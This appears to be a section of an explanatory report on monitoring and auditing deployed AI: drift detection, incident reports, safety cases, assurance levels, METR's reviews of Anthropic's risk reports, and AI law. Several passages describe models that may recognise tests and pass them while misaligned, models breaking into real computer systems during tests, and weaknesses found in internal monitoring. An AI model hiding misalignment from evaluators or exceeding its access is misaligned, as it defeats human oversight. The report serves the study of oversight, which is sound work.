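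A change in any of these may be harmless. During flu season, for example, a triage chatbot receives different messages, but its advice may be as good as before. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method meant to detect only harmful changes by using a second model to estimate the first model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the models that are difficult to check. In their test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed its limit.

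Detectors can also miss the change altogether. *SHIFT-JEV* tested detectors on streams of cases in which some categories became more common while individual cases looked the same as before. Every detector based on the inputs or on the model's confidence missed the change, but a simple statistical test on the model's decisions caught it in 95–99% of the shifted streams.

Such a test would compare how often the triage chatbot recommends each of the four urgency levels from week to week. If emergency referrals suddenly halved, the auditor would know that something had changed, but not whether patients were healthier or the chatbot was missing emergencies. Clinicians would still have to label some cases to find out.

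Severe drift can be much more obvious. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated software that identifies cyberattacks on one network dataset, then ran it on another. For each input, the software gives a set of plausible answers, which should seldom be empty. On the new data, the set was empty for 96–100% of inputs in all 12 tests. Anyone monitoring the share of empty sets would have known to recalibrate the software long before true labels arrived.

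### Incident reports and user reports

The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain a public record of AI incidents. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that each database applies its own criteria, so the counts aren't comparable. A workshop attendee added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If the number of reports doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested.

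Incident reports don't show how much a system was used, so they can't give a failure rate, just as crash reports can't give a crash rate without mileage. They also miss harm that nobody can see in an individual case. For example, a hiring tool may slightly lower thousands of people's chances without producing an incident that any one of them could report. But when a report reveals a new kind of failure, an auditor can search the logs for it and measure how common it is.

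Users can report problems directly, but those who do are usually not typical users. Attendees at the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users receive bad advice, and 10% of those 1,000 answer a survey, compared with 1% of everyone else. About 9% of responses will then come from users who received bad advice, although they are only 1% of all users.

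The bias can also go the other way. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly reassures may leave a good review. Rao and colleagues also cite research on people who don't report problems because reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can.

### Tests from outside

Outsiders can test a live system without the company's logs by using it as customers do. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes two common methods. In a sock puppet audit, researchers create accounts for invented people and record how the system treats them. In a data donation, real users give researchers their own records.

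Sock puppets let researchers control how users differ, for example by sending the same question from two accounts that differ only in age, just as researchers send employers matched résumés with different names. But invented people may not behave like real ones, and Diakopoulos considers data donated by real users more realistic. Donors are volunteers, though, so they may have the same biases as people who answer surveys.

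The study of ChatGPT Health was an outside test of a live product, so the researchers couldn't tell how often real patients describe emergencies like those in their invented cases. Outsiders may also not know when the company changes the model, so some test results may apply to a version no longer in use.

Each query takes time or money, so sequential tests help outside auditors by letting them stop as soon as they have enough evidence. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts these tests for auditors who query a classifier. If the system also reveals its scores, the auditor gets more information than a yes or no provides, but a test based on scores checks only a substitute for fairness in the decisions. For example, a lender's scores could differ between two groups without changing who gets a loan.

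### Obstacles inside organisations

Organisations are a bigger obstacle to auditing than the statistical methods they would have to use. An auditor can't run a test that needs 230 labelled cases without assembling the records of those cases. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that logs include the inputs, outputs, model version, settings, alerts and failures. The model version is particularly important because without it an auditor can't tell whether failures began with an update.

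Participants in NIST's workshops said logging across distributed infrastructure is difficult. A triage chatbot might use one company's model, another company's servers and a hospital's records system, with a different part of each conversation stored in each. Someone has to match these parts before a clinician can judge whether the advice was safe.

Logs are hard to share because they may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid it. Rao and colleagues cite transparency research that found developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore discover the same fault months apart.

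Cost was another common complaint. If a physician takes ten minutes per case, labelling 230 cases takes about 38 hours, which a large developer can easily afford. The cost rises when three physicians have to judge each case, when the auditor tracks 20 groups of patients, and when every update requires a new test. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds monthly or quarterly, and after any major change. Long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to review. Participants also said that qualified staff are hard to hire, and one warned that organisations without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident.

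Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring and who should fix what it finds. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A hospital can stop using a chatbot but needs the developer to retrain it, and the developer may never see the patient's records. Unless they agree beforehand who will respond to an alarm, each may wait for the other while patients keep receiving the advice that triggered it.

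## Auditors, access and levels of assurance

For most AI systems, the developer decides whether the test results, logs and incident reports show that the system is safe enough. Outsiders can check only the evidence the developer lets them see.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear and rail industries have written them for decades. A very short one for a triage chatbot might look like this.

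| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of adult emergencies |
| Evidence | Clinicians checked its answers to 500 test emergencies and found no dangerous advice |
| Argument | No failures in 500 cases puts the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, and the test cases resemble real emergencies |

The argument combines the zero-failure bound with a judgement that emergency doctors might make after reading a few hundred real messages. Suppose the doctors are wrong, because one real patient in ten describes the emergency too vaguely and the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a fifth of those patients. These patients alone would produce a failure rate of 2%, twice the limit.

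Writing the argument down lets a critic attack that assumption directly, but the weakest step in a long safety case can be hard to spot. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do such work, about one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. The survey also measured opinions about the model, which are only a proxy for what it can do.

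METR (2026) also faulted Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a "no" and for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

### What each auditor can see

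| Who checks | What they can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Training data, model internals, logs and colleagues | It works for the company it is checking |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The company can influence the timing, scope and publication |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may lack the specialists to interpret the evidence |
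| An outside researcher | The public product and published documents | Other versions, logs and safeguards stay hidden |

Most third-party assessments fall into the last row, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how outsiders should check the most advanced AI companies. When companies grant more access, the public rarely sees the contract. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally, but each company had a say in what METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

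Black-box access is enough to prove that a fault exists, but not to support most claims that a fault is absent. A researcher who gets lethal advice from a chatbot can publish the transcript as proof. But if a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor doesn't know whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Someone has to test a version without safeguards to find out how much damage the model could do if they failed. In the auditing game with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one limited to chatting with the model.

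Brundage and colleagues also describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the company:

- The company has other products. Its public chatbot may behave well while a version built for one hospital chain has weaker safeguards.
- The product changes. If an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, the old result may no longer apply, even though the underlying model is the same.
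- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A chatbot that gives sound advice in a single reply may cause harm when other software strings many replies together and acts on them.
- The weak point is elsewhere. A company may guard its public product carefully but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions about safety.

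### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence it warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters switched off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | One system has no glaring problems, assuming the company's statements are true |
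| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas sampled, assuming these are typical and it isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company is practising very sophisticated deception |
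| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits; several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is much weaker than reporting that the system can't help, because a more skilled attacker might get better results from it.

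At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests to check whether it reported the results honestly. Like spot checks of training records, this is good at catching general sloppiness but can easily miss a few carefully chosen false results.

AAL-4 draws on ideas from the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to trust each other's promises about AI. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

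They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A leading AI company could easily afford any of these, but a start-up selling a triage chatbot might struggle to pay for even an AAL-1 audit.

Each assurance level in the proposal specifies what goes into an audit, but nobody has measured how often audits at that level reach the right answer. The safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial equipment have the same gap. Researchers could estimate how often audits are right by planting faults for auditors to find, as they do in auditing games, although at AAL-2 they would need to plant misleading company records as well as flawed models. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, and those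 organisations might get more work if companies adopted the paper's recommendations.

An audit's conclusion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true, whatever the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the live product automatically.

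### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 contains one of the most detailed safety cases an AI company has published. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Overall, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". Other claims concern how well Anthropic's safeguards would limit any damage.

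Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments. They draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument concludes only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

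Several arguments are much stronger than one only if they don't share a flaw. These arguments might share one, because a misaligned model that recognises tests could pass those tests. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if its tests would have exposed misalignment in those models too. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, among the limitations of its argument, and METR (2026) raised it in March as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report.

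METR published its review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the safety case's first claim much more persuasive than its claims about the models' goals and whether Anthropic would stop the models.

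They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A test that gives the same reassuring result for safe and unsafe models is no evidence of safety. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the safety argument has to be made again for every more capable successor.

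Jurkovic and colleagues read a fuller version of the report than Anthropic published. Some of the examples it withheld led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the published version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a good argument for giving auditors more access.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they checked an argument rather than the models themselves. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the process.

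Nobody attached a probability to "low". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because of recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The final rating therefore depended on a judgement about how far to trust the safety case. That judgement may well have been wise, but outsiders can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low", or what rating would make Anthropic withdraw a model.

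### Embedded assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also sets the condition that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI announced its own arrangements the next month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

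| Assessors | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture | Less than METR's | More limited rights |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

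On November 5, METR published a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, and it will apply to much of the evidence that outsiders most want to see.

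METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

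Critics doubt that such arrangements can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for three reasons: METR's staff are too close to the people they assess, there are too few of them, and METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On the first point, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

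The last objection is the hardest to answer. The supervisors whom regulators place inside banks represent an agency with legal powers, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to these supervisors, but METR has no power to stop a release, although it can publish a warning.

More money helps with staffing only up to a point. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but advanced AI companies often want to hire the people best qualified to assess them. Each additional assessor with deep access is also another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

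Deep access has already helped auditors find problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI also found some. Preparing for outside scrutiny can also reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and reported three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious.

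It's harder to tell whether familiarity has softened METR's judgement. In its reviews of the February and August reports, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or questioned its thresholds, but each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low. Honest assessors would do the same if the risk really was low, but so would assessors who felt free to criticise a company's methods and were reluctant to reject its conclusion. Outsiders could tell which explanation was right by examining the evidence, so the redactions are a more serious problem than the social ties.

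Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore wants assessors to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the assessors, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

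Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential access, because some evidence will always be too sensitive to publish. They would protect independence in other ways:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they audit.
- At AAL-3, someone other than the company would pay them.
- If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst about what it was hiding.
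- A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one already does for American accountancy firms. It could read full reports that the public can't.

This last idea would best answer the critics, because someone independent of both the company and the auditor could check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. It would need government backing to have any power over the companies or the auditors.

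### What the law requires

A law can specify a metric, a method for measuring safety, or only a process, such as writing and following a plan. The main American and European measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | A process that must include metrics, which the developer chooses |
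| California's SB 53 | In force | A process: publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | A similar process |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm |

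The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety metric. Developers of systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act doesn't specify the metrics or thresholds. A developer of hiring software could choose the impact ratio with a minimum of 0.8, or something much easier to meet.

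Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. Europe's standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first standard to reach public consultation, in late 2025, covered quality management, so it too describes a process. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, developers may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

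California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to be fined than one that commits to a precise limit. The law also requires these companies to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. New York City's hiring law specifies a metric and requires an independent auditor, but sets no limit on the metric's value.

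None of the three federal proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The regulator could develop the metrics that existing laws leave out, although most parts of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. That bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts don't need an agreed metric to decide liability, because they look at harm that has already happened, but liability would give developers and their insurers a financial reason to find a metric that predicts harm.

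The companies are trying to influence these rules. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would have been better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.
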